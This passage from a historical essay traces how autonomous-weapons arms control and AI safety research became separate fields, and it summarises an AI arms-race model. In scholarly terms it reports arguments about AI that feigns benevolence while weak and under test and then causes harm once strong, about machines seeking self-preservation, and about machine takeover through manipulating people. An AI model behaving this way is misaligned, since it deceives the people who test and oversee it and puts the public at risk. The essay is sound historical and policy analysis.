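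This argument applies only to weapons with much more autonomy than the modern definition of an autonomous weapon requires. If a drone mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the officer who launched it knowing its error rate is responsible in the ordinary way, as Sparrow accepted. Even with a more advanced machine, the gap in responsibility may be smaller than he thought. Releasing a weapon that nobody can predict is reckless, and a court could punish the officer for it. But the relatives would still not learn who decided to kill those particular people, because nobody made that decision.

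Sparrow's example is also a case of misalignment, though he did not use the word. In a note, he suggested that an army might program its AI to preserve friendly forces, attack enemy morale and gather data on new munitions, and that the AI could decide on the bombing by calculating from these objectives. While Yudkowsky was asking how to build an AI that would not do such things, Sparrow asked whom to blame afterwards. He found nobody, and concluded that armies should not use such an AI.

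In 2002, the manager of Future Combat Systems assured Sparrow that a person would approve every use of lethal force. Sparrow did not expect that requirement to last, because battles were getting faster and an enemy could jam the radio links. Once one country could do without human approval, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. Leitl had made a similar argument to the Extropians in 2000, but he was predicting who would win, while Sparrow was arguing for objecting early.

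### Sharkey on telling civilians from combatants

Sharkey first argued that machines of the time could not perceive enough to distinguish combatants from civilians, which the laws of war require attackers to do. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors might show that something was a human being, but not much more. To program a robot not to shoot civilians, a programmer would also need a usable definition of a civilian, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions mostly defines one as someone who is not a combatant.

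Sharkey granted that robots might do no worse than ordinary bombardment if every fighter wore a clear uniform or a radio tag. But armies wanted robots for fighting insurgents, who wear neither. To recognise an insurgent, a machine would have to understand what people intend. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Rogers had made a similar point on SL4 about the man who hides his gun.

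Insurgencies are much harder because fighters are a small share of the population. Suppose 10,000 men live in a valley, 100 of them are fighters, and a drone's classifier correctly classifies 99 per cent of the men in each group. It identifies 99 of the fighters but also mistakes 99 of the other 9,900 men for fighters, so half of the people on its target list are innocent. If half the men in the valley were fighters, the same classifier would be wrong about only one target in a hundred.

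Sharkey also argued that no machine could judge proportionality. The law allows an attack that incidentally kills civilians if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths would be justified by killing a particular enemy commander or destroying a particular bridge, and Sharkey admitted that human commanders also have to make a subjective judgement. In one of his examples, CIA operators of a Predator mistook an Afghan man for Osama bin Laden in 2002 and killed three people, who had reportedly been looking for scrap metal. People made that mistake, so the example is weak evidence for leaving the decision to people.

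Sharkey had a better example in the BLU-108, an American munition that came down by parachute and released four warheads that searched for hot objects such as vehicles. The warheads could not tell a tank from a bus, and Sharkey thought the weapon was lawful only because a person judged where to drop it. The warheads also reached only about 820 feet, while a mobile robot with the same sensors could make the same mistake as far away as its fuel would take it. In 2008 the US Air Force asked companies for submunitions that could find a moving target again after losing it. Sharkey worried that if a targeted truck overtook a school bus, the weapon might attack the bus.

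Sharkey wanted governments to ban or severely restrict such weapons until they had discussed how a machine might pass an "innocents discrimination test". In *The art of war*, published in The Engineer, he estimated that reliable recognition of friend and foe was 50 years away. Machine vision has improved much faster than that suggests, though machines that can recognise a rifle are still far from being able to determine why someone is carrying it. His argument about civilians depends on the limits of the technology, so it weakens as the technology improves. It would support using a robot that did better than soldiers on his test.

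### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, hoped to build such a robot, and the US Army paid for the research. In his 2007 report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, he wrote that he was aiming for robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, 2008). He hoped nobody would ever need them, but he thought war was inevitable and wanted to reduce civilian deaths.

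Arkin's case depended partly on how badly people behave. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He argued that a robot would not get angry or tired, or want revenge for a dead friend. It would have no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had identified its target. It could also refuse an illegal order without fearing its commander.

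The central part of Arkin's design was the "ethical governor", a program that would check the robot's decision to attack before its weapons could fire. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes how it would work. Suppose the drone over the valley detects four men on a road and its control software generates a command to fire a missile. The governor turns the sensor data into statements it can check, for instance that the men have rifles and that the nearest house is 60 metres away. It then compares the proposed attack with prohibitions from the laws of war and the army's rules of engagement. If the attack breaks any prohibition, the governor stops it. Otherwise, the attack can go ahead only if the drone's orders require it.

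The governor next checks proportionality. It estimates how well each available weapon and line of attack would work and how much it would harm civilians, then compares that harm with the target's military importance. It chooses the least harmful option that would still succeed. If even that option would do too much harm, the drone does not fire.

Another safeguard Arkin planned would add up unexpected harm, as a simple form of guilt, and disable the weapons once the total was too high. A further one would tell the operator before a mission what he was taking responsibility for. This partly answers Sparrow, although an operator who accepts responsibility may still be unable to predict what the machine will do.

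The governor protects against some of the ways the farmers could die better than others. If an operator orders an attack on people he knows to be farmers, the governor can block it. If the classifier has mistaken four hoes for four rifles, the governor applies its rules to a false report and allows the attack. It also cannot restrain an army that writes bad rules of engagement. Arkin recognised how hard it would be to turn legal principles into logic that a machine could use in real time.

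Sharkey (2008), in *The grim reality of robots at war*, objected to the idea of an "artificial conscience" and to its usefulness as public relations for the weapons. Human Rights Watch later argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because doing so requires understanding a person's intentions. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, an interview from the previous year, rather liked the governor, but wanted it to warn human operators before they made a mistake. He did not believe it could do better than people in general, because situations keep arising that its designers have not foreseen. He also said that a robot could not interpret the laws of war for itself, so it would be following its designers' interpretation. He added that rules of engagement are sometimes vague or inconsistent, and that even people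 do not always know how to apply them.

Arkin had no evidence from combat that his robots would outperform soldiers. His best argument, that a robot need not shoot to save itself, also supports remote control, because the operator of an unmanned machine is in no danger and can wait to see whether a man in a dark room shoots first. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch told Singer that Israeli drones, which had human operators, were the "single most distinguishing weapons" he had seen, because they could watch a target for minutes or hours. Autonomy would add protection from an operator's anger or fatigue and let the machine work when the radio link failed, but these benefits are smaller than Arkin's comparison with soldiers under fire implies.

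In January 2009, in Opinio Juris' *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"*, the lawyer Kenneth Anderson rejected a forecast that the army would have robot snipers within ten years. But he compared firing decisions with medical diagnosis, where a machine might one day be so much better than a doctor that ignoring it would be malpractice. He asked whether it might eventually be a war crime for a human, rather than a robot, to decide to fire.

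### Asaro on just war

Asaro replied that better aim is not enough. Just war theory has separate standards for whether a country is right to go to war and for how it fights. Arkin's governor concerns only how it fights, so a robot army that never harmed a civilian could still be used to conquer a peaceful neighbour.

Asaro held that even on the battlefield, permission to kill requires more than correctly identifying an enemy soldier. Killing soldiers who are retreating just before a certain surrender is legal but may be wrong. If a soldier has to pose a threat before anyone may kill him, it is unclear whether threatening a robot counts. Asaro also doubted that any algorithm could weigh a military target against the school next to it, because people would have to supply the values.

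Asaro admitted that autonomous robots might kill fewer people than a cruise missile would if a commander had already chosen a valid target. But robots also give commanders new options. He pointed to American drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. He thought the government would not have risked pilots or commandos there so freely. These drones were flown by remote control, so a law that kept a human in the loop would not have addressed his complaint.

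Asaro wanted an international ban on autonomous lethal systems and a requirement for "significant human involvement" in every use of lethal force, though he left the meaning of that phrase to negotiators. He did not think just war theory alone could justify the ban, because it is hard to use the theory to rule out a weapon that both sides are willing to face. Treaties depend on mutual interest, and he said the treaty against anti-personnel mines succeeded because politicians could look good and save money by giving up a weapon that hardly affected the balance of power. This is a problem for his own proposal, because governments will be much less willing to give up autonomous weapons if they are as decisive as Leitl and Sparrow expected.

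### The committee that met in Sheffield

Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann had been reading one another's papers. In September 2009 they met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recall in *Armed military robots* (2013) that American military plans had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, but governments had not discussed them internationally. Moral Machines' *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009) reported the committee's fear that the principle of keeping a "man in the loop" would erode.

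ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on governments to start discussing arms control for military robots and whether such robots would make war more likely. It asked them to consider a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also proposed banning robot space weapons and the arming of unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and limiting the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems.

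Only the proposed ban on autonomous systems follows from Sparrow's and Sharkey's arguments. The proposed limits on remote-controlled machines address a danger between states, since a long-range robot fleet near a border could threaten a surprise attack even if a person controlled every gun. Events in Pakistan gave some support to the worry that war would become more frequent. In *War Machines*, a 2010 article for Scientific American, Singer counted more than 130 drone strikes there, over three times the number of manned bomber strikes in the opening round of the Kosovo war. He wrote that Congress had not debated the drone strikes at all.

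No government backed the committee, and The Register (2010) wrote that "nobody serious" had paid attention to Sharkey's "robofear". By May 2014, a wider campaign had begun and governments had opened talks at the United Nations. Sharkey (2014) then announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the first part of the mission was complete.

### Gubrud and Altmann's route from nanotechnology

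The committee's interest in stability between states came largely from Altmann, who had come to robots through his work on nanotechnology. In 2004 he and Gubrud, whose 1997 paper had warned of automated arms races, published an article on military nanotechnology. In his book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann argued for preventive arms control, in which governments agree to limit a weapon before they deploy it. Very small robots were among the weapons he wanted to restrict.

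Gubrud presented the first draft of what became the Berlin Statement at ICRAC's first large workshop, held in Berlin in September 2010. A majority of the participants approved the statement, and 21 people signed it, including Lucy Suchman, who had helped found CPSR almost thirty years earlier. It was firmer than the Sheffield statement. It described letting machines decide on the use of force as unacceptable, and required that at least one person be accountable for every such decision. It also sought limits on the number, range and endurance of remote-controlled machines, and on armed robots below a minimum size. The limit on small robots resembles Altmann's work on nanotechnology.

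The Berlin Statement answers the argument that armies will need autonomy to win. If the rule made robots less effective, especially against each other, the signatories would welcome that as arms control. They hoped it would help prevent "the loss of human control over the maintenance of security" and its surrender to an armed technology. Such a rule works only if each side can check that the other is obeying it. An inspector can count aircraft, but two drones that look identical may differ only in software that lets one attack without approval.

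About two years later, Gubrud questioned the legal arguments his colleagues relied on in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the committee did not endorse. He argued that people also misidentify targets in smoke and darkness and judge proportionality without a formula. A robot that can recognise one particular man, he added, may be less dangerous to the man's neighbours than a 500-pound bomb on the roof. He thought that if the only problem were that early machines are bad at distinguishing combatants from civilians, the remedy would be to regulate them until they improved. He wanted governments to adopt human control as a new principle, with an exception for weapons that defend people against incoming missiles.

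Gubrud feared that conflict would become "an autonomous force". Wars between people can end because the people who suffer in them decide they have had enough. Machines might go on fighting for the military goals in their programs after the human reasons for the war had gone. This resembles what he had feared in 1997, but he now proposed a rule about who may decide to kill, instead of the single global security regime he had once wanted. Such a rule is easier to campaign for, but it would not stop the build-up of self-replicating factories that had worried him most in 1997.

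Altmann continued to work on the balance between states. In a 2013 article, he argued that even the leading military powers might gain in the long run from a complete ban on new armed unmanned vehicles, because their lead would not last. He conceded that they were unlikely to agree to one soon.

### What the founders said about superintelligence

The founders knew about the futurists' forecasts. In his 2007 paper, Sparrow cited Kurzweil and Moravec, who predicted that machines will surpass people, and he thought armies would inevitably use such AI if it came. He used the forecasts to show that his question was worth asking, though he did not believe machines would ever become moral persons.

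Sharkey was more dismissive of AI. In a 2007 newspaper article, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality*, he warned of giving life-and-death decisions to "machines that are not bright enough to be called stupid". In August 2009 he complained that the military's view of AI came from science fiction, as Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported. He thought it was dangerous to expect too much of AI, because generals would then trust unintelligent weapons.

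Asaro had come to robot ethics partly through reviewing a book by Moravec, and in 2009 he called its ideas "pretty wild speculations". He said that decisions in robot wars might end tens or hundreds of lives at a time, "unless you are worried about robots taking over". He also distrusted arguments that relied on enormous stakes. Supporters of missile defence had wanted to automate the response to a nuclear attack because people would be too slow. Asaro replied that such an attack was improbable, while an automated system could fail in many ways, so the system might be more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. The same comparison of risks would have been useful to the Extropians when they argued about bombing AI laboratories.

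Yet Asaro did ask, in his paper *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, whether other countries could justly intervene if robots seized control of a nation, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*. In the 2009 interview, he also worried, as Drexler had in 1986, that robot armies would let small groups dominate large populations or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators. The robots Asaro feared here would need to be obedient, but not superintelligent.

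Singer considered a machine takeover at more length in May 2009, prompted by a new *Terminator* film. He thought the machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power, more intelligence than people but none of their good qualities, and the ability to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves, and that humans would have to have no working fail-safes. He doubted that any army would build in a survival instinct, since the point of using robots was that losing one did not matter. Omohundro had argued the year before that a machine could protect itself without such an instinct. Singer acknowledged that a superintelligent machine might get around all four conditions, for example by manipulating people into doing what it needed.

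Futurists were still reading about armed robots. The transhumanist magazine H+ interviewed Asaro in May 2009, as Engadget's *Philosopher ponders the implications of robot warfare* (2009) noted. That December, the blogger Nikola Danaylov argued in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots* (2009) that armed robots alone did not threaten humanity's position, but that the better people armed and trained their machines, the more able the machines would be to destroy humanity if they ever wanted to. He also expected people to fight one another over whether to allow the Singularity. Like Leitl, he said little about why a machine would want to destroy anyone.

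Someone also posted the whole of Singer's Scientific American article to the AGI list. The sender wanted members to discuss it "technologically", because military robots seemed to be the closest thing to real AGI and the most likely source of early advances. In the covering note, the sender did not mention the article's questions about law, accountability or whether robots would make war easier. It is unclear whether anyone replied. The comparison with AGI overstated the robots' autonomy, since soldiers still steered most of the ones Singer described.

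## Why two separate fields formed, 2009 to 2014

In the year ICRAC's founders met in Sheffield, the AI profession was examining both their concern and the Singularity Institute's. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated genetic engineering in 1975.

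### The panel at Asilomar

The panel would have been a good place for the two groups to meet, but AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists none of ICRAC's founders and no one from the Singularity Institute among the panel's 25 members. Most of the members were AI researchers at universities or companies.

The panel also divided the subject much as the two groups later would, giving questions about control of machines and liability for weapons decisions to different subgroups. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three subgroups. The first considered the public's fears of losing control of intelligent machines. The second took nearer problems, such as privacy and criminals' use of AI. The third discussed ethics and law, including who would be liable when a machine made or advised on decisions about medical treatment or "the targeting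 of weapons".

The subgroup on control reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The chairs did not explain why the outcomes were unlikely, though they remarked elsewhere that many AI scientists found their field's progress disappointingly slow. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and the group generally supported research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

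The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) again covered the two subjects together. The researchers at Asilomar had generally discounted superintelligence, but they agreed that robots able to kill autonomously "are either already here or will be soon". Horvitz compared the excitement about the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Mainstream AI researchers in 2009 considered killer robots a much more respectable worry than superintelligence.

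In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that warnings about AI had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. By then, however, autonomous weapons and AI alignment each had their own organisations.

### The "Terminator" problem

Journalists readily combined the two subjects because a film had already done so. In *Terminator Salvation*, released in May 2009, a military computer network has turned on humanity and commands an army of robots. For the film's release, CBS News' *How Close Is "Terminator"-Like World?* reported Singer's counts of real military robots, then asked what would happen if scientists gave machines a desire for self-preservation. That July, EarthSky's *Are robot wars cause for real concern?* described a reporter's conversation with Bostrom,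 who had said that a superintelligent machine could achieve whatever it wanted, so its goals had to be friendly to people. The reporter summarized the danger as "that's right, the Terminator".

In October 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, that if people and a much smarter AI had different goals, they would compete for resources and the people would lose. She said that getting the AI's goals right would take even more care than looking after nuclear weapons. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* presented her argument as a plan to "head off the Skynet take over". Supporters also used *The Terminator*. Gizmodo's *Give $1 to Stop Terminators. Seriously* asked readers to donate to the institute, which then had eight full-time staff and an annual budget of less than $1 million.

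Military scientists faced the same comparison. In 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an unarmed robot helicopter, which flew towards Washington for half an hour before its operators regained control. When Popular Science asked Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, about such failures for *The Terminator Scenario*, he said that machines taking over is "not how things fail". He was more afraid that the armed forces would give machines important jobs and discover years later that the machines could not do them.

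Both groups had reasons to distance themselves from the film. Sharkey already thought that generals expected too much of AI, and Skynet could only raise their expectations. The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) expected machines as clever as Skynet, but did not expect them to hate anyone. Its summary of the case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (about 2010), argues under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that an AI might have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live. The summary mentions autonomous robots only as one means by which a superintelligence could act on the world.

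By 2013, some readers of LessWrong thought killer robots fell outside "AI risk". In *Near-Term Risk*, a member argued that such weapons threatened democracy because drones, unlike human soldiers, cannot refuse to fire on their country's own people. Another member objected that "AI risk" meant risk from AI smarter than people, and that the problem with an armed drone was how much power it had been given. The first member had already removed the phrase "AI risk" from the post, in case it led readers to ignore the argument.

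The member also said they had "absolutely scoured the internet" about six months earlier for anything on robot soldiers and the balance of power, and had found no organisation working on the problem, "not even MIRI". But Human Rights Watch had published the same argument in November 2012, warning that emotionless robots would suit dictators who feared their troops might turn on them. ICRAC had existed since 2009, and a campaign had begun in April 2013. One person replied that people working on machine ethics studied such things, but spent more of their time on the laws of war.

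### The campaign, the Pentagon directive and Bostrom's book

*Losing Humanity*, the report that contained the warning about dictators, appeared on 19 November 2012. Human Rights Watch wrote it with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, and the report called on governments to ban their development, production and use by treaty before they existed. It also recommended a code of conduct for roboticists. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon and can override it. The proposed ban covered weapons with such a supervisor if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference, for example if the operator had only half a second to object.

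Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons, which regulated such weapons but did not ban them. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though some human-supervised defensive systems were exempt. The directive also required realistic testing to reduce the chance of unintended attacks.

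Lawyers quickly joined the argument. Schmitt (2013), a specialist in the laws of war, began his reply to Human Rights Watch with Seneca's remark that a sword is only "a tool in the killer's hands". He argued that an army's unlawful use of an autonomous weapon, like that of a rifle, would not make the weapon itself unlawful. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Several of its leaders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on autonomous weapons while they discussed the issue.

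Autonomous weapons gained a diplomatic forum in May 2014, when governments held their first expert meeting on them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Arkin and Sharkey both spoke. In July, Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which soon became the best-known statement of the concern about superintelligence. Bostrom built on Omohundro's argument about goals and added that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. States appear in the book mainly as possible builders of such a machine.

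### Explaining the split

The groups feared different kinds of machine. Human Rights Watch feared robots that understood people too poorly. Some roboticists had suggested using "strong AI", which would imitate human thought, to make robots obey the laws of war, but the Singularity Institute regarded such a machine as the danger. Progress in AI that weakens Sharkey's argument about civilians makes the argument about superintelligence more urgent.

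This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the fields separated when they did, because people had discussed both fears on the same mailing list in 2000 and still discussed them together in some places ten years later. *Risks from computers like Terminator II* (2010) records an exchange on the Lifeboat Foundation's discussion list, where Goertzel defended a design for an AI with stable goals. His correspondent asked how the AI would measure human happiness, and wondered whether the *Terminator* future would result from putting real intelligence in charge of military operations from space.

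The two concerns also shared a technical problem, the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems. In 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun in South Africa swivelled out of control during an exercise and killed nine soldiers. Air Force scientists told Popular Science that building an autonomous system was much easier than proving it would behave as intended, and that the proof got harder as systems began to learn. The AAAI panel had asked for research on the same problem without mentioning weapons, so someone who studied how to verify a learning system could have worked for either group.

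Differences in profession explain more of the split. An email list is easy to join, and a subscriber can write about both treaties and goal systems, but an organisation has to hire people with particular skills. The Singularity Institute hired people with mathematical and programming skills and presented its work at its own summits and at conferences on AGI or the philosophy of computing. The campaign needed lawyers, experience of treaty negotiations and the attention of diplomats. Someone who did well in Geneva had little reason to attend the Singularity Summit, and vice versa.

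The best evidence on how advocacy organisations choose their issues comes from *Lost Causes* (2014) by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Carpenter interviewed people who worked in human security organisations and ran focus groups with them. She found that how serious a problem is does not determine whether it gets a campaign. A few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and they consider whether an issue suits their mandate, whether their partners want it and who is proposing it. In one of her cases, specialists had warned about autonomous weapons for years, but a global campaign formed only after Human Rights Watch took up the issue.

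Carpenter's findings suggest why superintelligence was missing from the campaign, though she was not trying to explain its absence. Human Rights Watch said its concern was protecting civilians in war. Superintelligence had no victims to interview and broke no existing law, and no earlier treaty offered a model for banning it. ICRAC's history fits this explanation. Its 2009 statement covered much more than autonomous weapons, whereas the 2013 campaign concentrated on one ban. Even some of ICRAC's own concerns were too broad for the campaign, and superintelligence would have been an even broader one.

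Another common explanation, that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement prefer neglected causes, fits the early years poorly. The movement looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, and in 2009, when no government backed ICRAC, killer robots were at least as neglected as superintelligence. The movement's best-known charity evaluator, GiveWell, did not favour the Singularity Institute either. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks, but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He added in the comments that he preferred projects with tangible results in the short or medium term, because they could be checked against reality. A treaty campaign would have met that standard more easily than research on Friendly AI.

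The size of the danger probably influenced the safety side more than how neglected it was. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a recruiting post from 2010, described the institute's work to avert human extinction as "the world's most important task". Anyone who accepted that had to rank even an army of killer robots lower, unless it threatened the whole species. Neglect became a better reason to leave weapons alone after 2013, because an international campaign was already working on them.

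The institute's own summary dismissed a restrictive global treaty as very difficult to enforce, much as More had in 2000. John McGinnis, a law professor who belonged to neither group, shows how this libertarian distrust of regulation could separate the two issues. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, treated uncontrollable machines and robot armies as "twin fears" and thought both overblown. He argued that regulating AI would empower "the worst nations on earth", and that battlefield robots might make war less destructive. But he wanted the United States to fund research on friendly AI. Somebody who opposes bans can therefore still work on the superintelligence problem, but would find very little to do in the campaign against killer robots.

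But by 2012 not everyone on the safety side was hostile to governments. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy, began with 25 example questions, including whether researchers could work on Friendly AI on a seastead (a floating settlement outside any country's control), how to deal with governments, and how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. None of the 25 was about autonomous weapons. One commenter recommended giving military development of AI priority over commercial and academic work.

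The same commenter warned that anything that made the subject look like "an area for cranks" was bad publicity. Fear of ridicule affected both groups. Karnofsky regretted that many people laughed off the risks of AI. A reader of the LessWrong post on killer robots declined to spread the word, partly because doomsday predictions damage people's credibility. Campaigners who had spent years persuading diplomats that killer robots were not science fiction would hardly have wanted to bring up Skynet, but they were willing to put "killer robots" in their campaign's name. The public did not seem to find the subject absurd. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Carpenter commissioned in 2013, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons.

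The groups also disagreed about publicity. A campaign needs ministers to understand that a weapon could be dangerous, but some people on the safety side feared that ministers who understood how powerful AI could be would hurry to build it. Brian Tomasik, who researched how to reduce suffering in the far future, reports in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that a friend gave him this warning. He took it seriously but concluded that discussing the race was probably not too risky. Films had already spread the idea, and nobody could design inspections without telling governments what to inspect.

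Tomasik also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the armed forces might try to prevent dangerous AI. The consensus was that they would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

### How the safety side studied arms races

AI safety researchers left killer robots to others but kept studying arms races. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions at a European philosophy conference in July 2009. He and Stuart Armstrong, later of the Future of Humanity Institute, developed the argument in an abstract for a book on the Singularity.

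Shulman and Armstrong explained that they were not writing about drones because a country slightly behind in drone warfare can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Drones therefore do not greatly disturb the balance between leading powers. An intelligence explosion might, because it would speed up the invention of everything else. If AI made military research a hundred times faster, a three-month lead would be equal to 25 years of ordinary progress. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and Shulman and Armstrong thought that similar gaps in AI development could let the leader disarm its rivals.

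This is close to Gubrud's 1997 argument, but with generations of technology in place of numbers of machines. Shulman and Armstrong did not cite Gubrud. They also gave a reason why the AI might turn on its owners, which his paper had not done. Drawing on Omohundro, they argued that an AI could seem benevolent while it was weak and under test, and then do great harm once it was strong. Careful developers could probably avoid this if they had time. But in a race, the winner would get the benefits of speed while everybody shared the risk.

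For the same reason, they thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from nuclear treaties. But they expected an AI treaty to be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch researchers and computers throughout each country, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish. They were probably too pessimistic about detection, since the leading systems of the 2020s have needed enormous data centres full of scarce chips. Researchers still work on verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviewed how inspectors had monitored three types of nuclear treaty, and Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) looked for lessons about AI in the test ban negotiations of the 1960s.

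The first reader to comment on the abstract asked whether a race between companies should be considered too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published about two years later, presents a model that applies to either kind of race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

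A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* points, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. Its risk of causing a disaster if it wins also rises by one point, but this hurts it only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two bitter rivals and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five, each team expects to win only a fifth of the time and has less reason to be safe, so the chance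 of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

These are some results from the model's formulas:

| Teams (*n*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Its own capability | 33% |
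| 2 | 2 | 1 | Every team's capability | 42% |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger in this example, and so does doubling the range of capability, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger, because a team that finds out it is weak has a reason to gamble. If every team's capability is public, the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival can set its safety at 0.3, because the rival could then draw level only by taking no precautions at all. That still leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

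This result doesn't necessarily count against arms control treaties, which usually depend on making rivals' forces visible. The model covers only information about capability, whereas an inspector might also be able to confirm that a rival was taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and suggested joint projects and shared technology as ways to reduce enmity. They also thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case with no information, since nobody knew how hard AI was. Companies now publish test scores within days of finishing an AI model, which brings them closer to the more dangerous case.

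The model connects misuse to misalignment, which Bostrom's 2002 list had kept separate. A government that expects its rival to use a working AI for conquest will assign a high value to *e*. It then skimps on safety, and its own AI causes the disaster. If so, a treaty or a reputation for restraint could make AI safer without anyone solving the problem of goals. But the size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody has tested, such as a single race with a single prize, and the model leaves out weapons that an unfinished AI might already control.

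Tomasik was unusual in reading both literatures. His essay, which he updated until 2016, quotes Gubrud on killer robots, recommends Gubrud's 1997 paper, and summarises a talk in which Altmann called for inspections of military nanotechnology "anytime, anywhere". Tomasik thought that military robots were a likely origin for general AI because a robot, unlike Google's search engine, needs goals and a broad range of abilities. General systems instead came from companies that trained models on text. He suspected that MIRI's kind of research was more valuable than work on international cooperation, but thought cooperation was a good cause for donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

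### How far apart the groups were

No published study seems to have counted citations or joint papers between autonomous weapons research and AI safety. The nearest evidence is about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies existing harms such as biased software. *Mind the Gap!* (Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve machine learning and language processing conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the fields, so most of the contact depended on a small number of people.

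Those percentages should not be applied to autonomous weapons, because the study did not cover the law journals, diplomatic papers and campaigners' reports where much of the work on weapons appears. The gap between weapons and safety research may well be wider than the gap between safety and ethics, whose researchers at least submit papers to the same conferences. The study also begins more than ten years after the split, so it cannot show what caused it.

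The reference lists of the early safety papers are a small sample, but they also include little work on weapons. The Singularity Institute's summary has 23 references, and none is a study of military robots. Shulman and Armstrong's abstract has 26, including two books on military robots, by Singer and Arkin, which it cites in the passage that sets drones aside. *Racing to the Precipice* has seven, and none concerns weapons or the history of arms races.

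### The case for a division of labour

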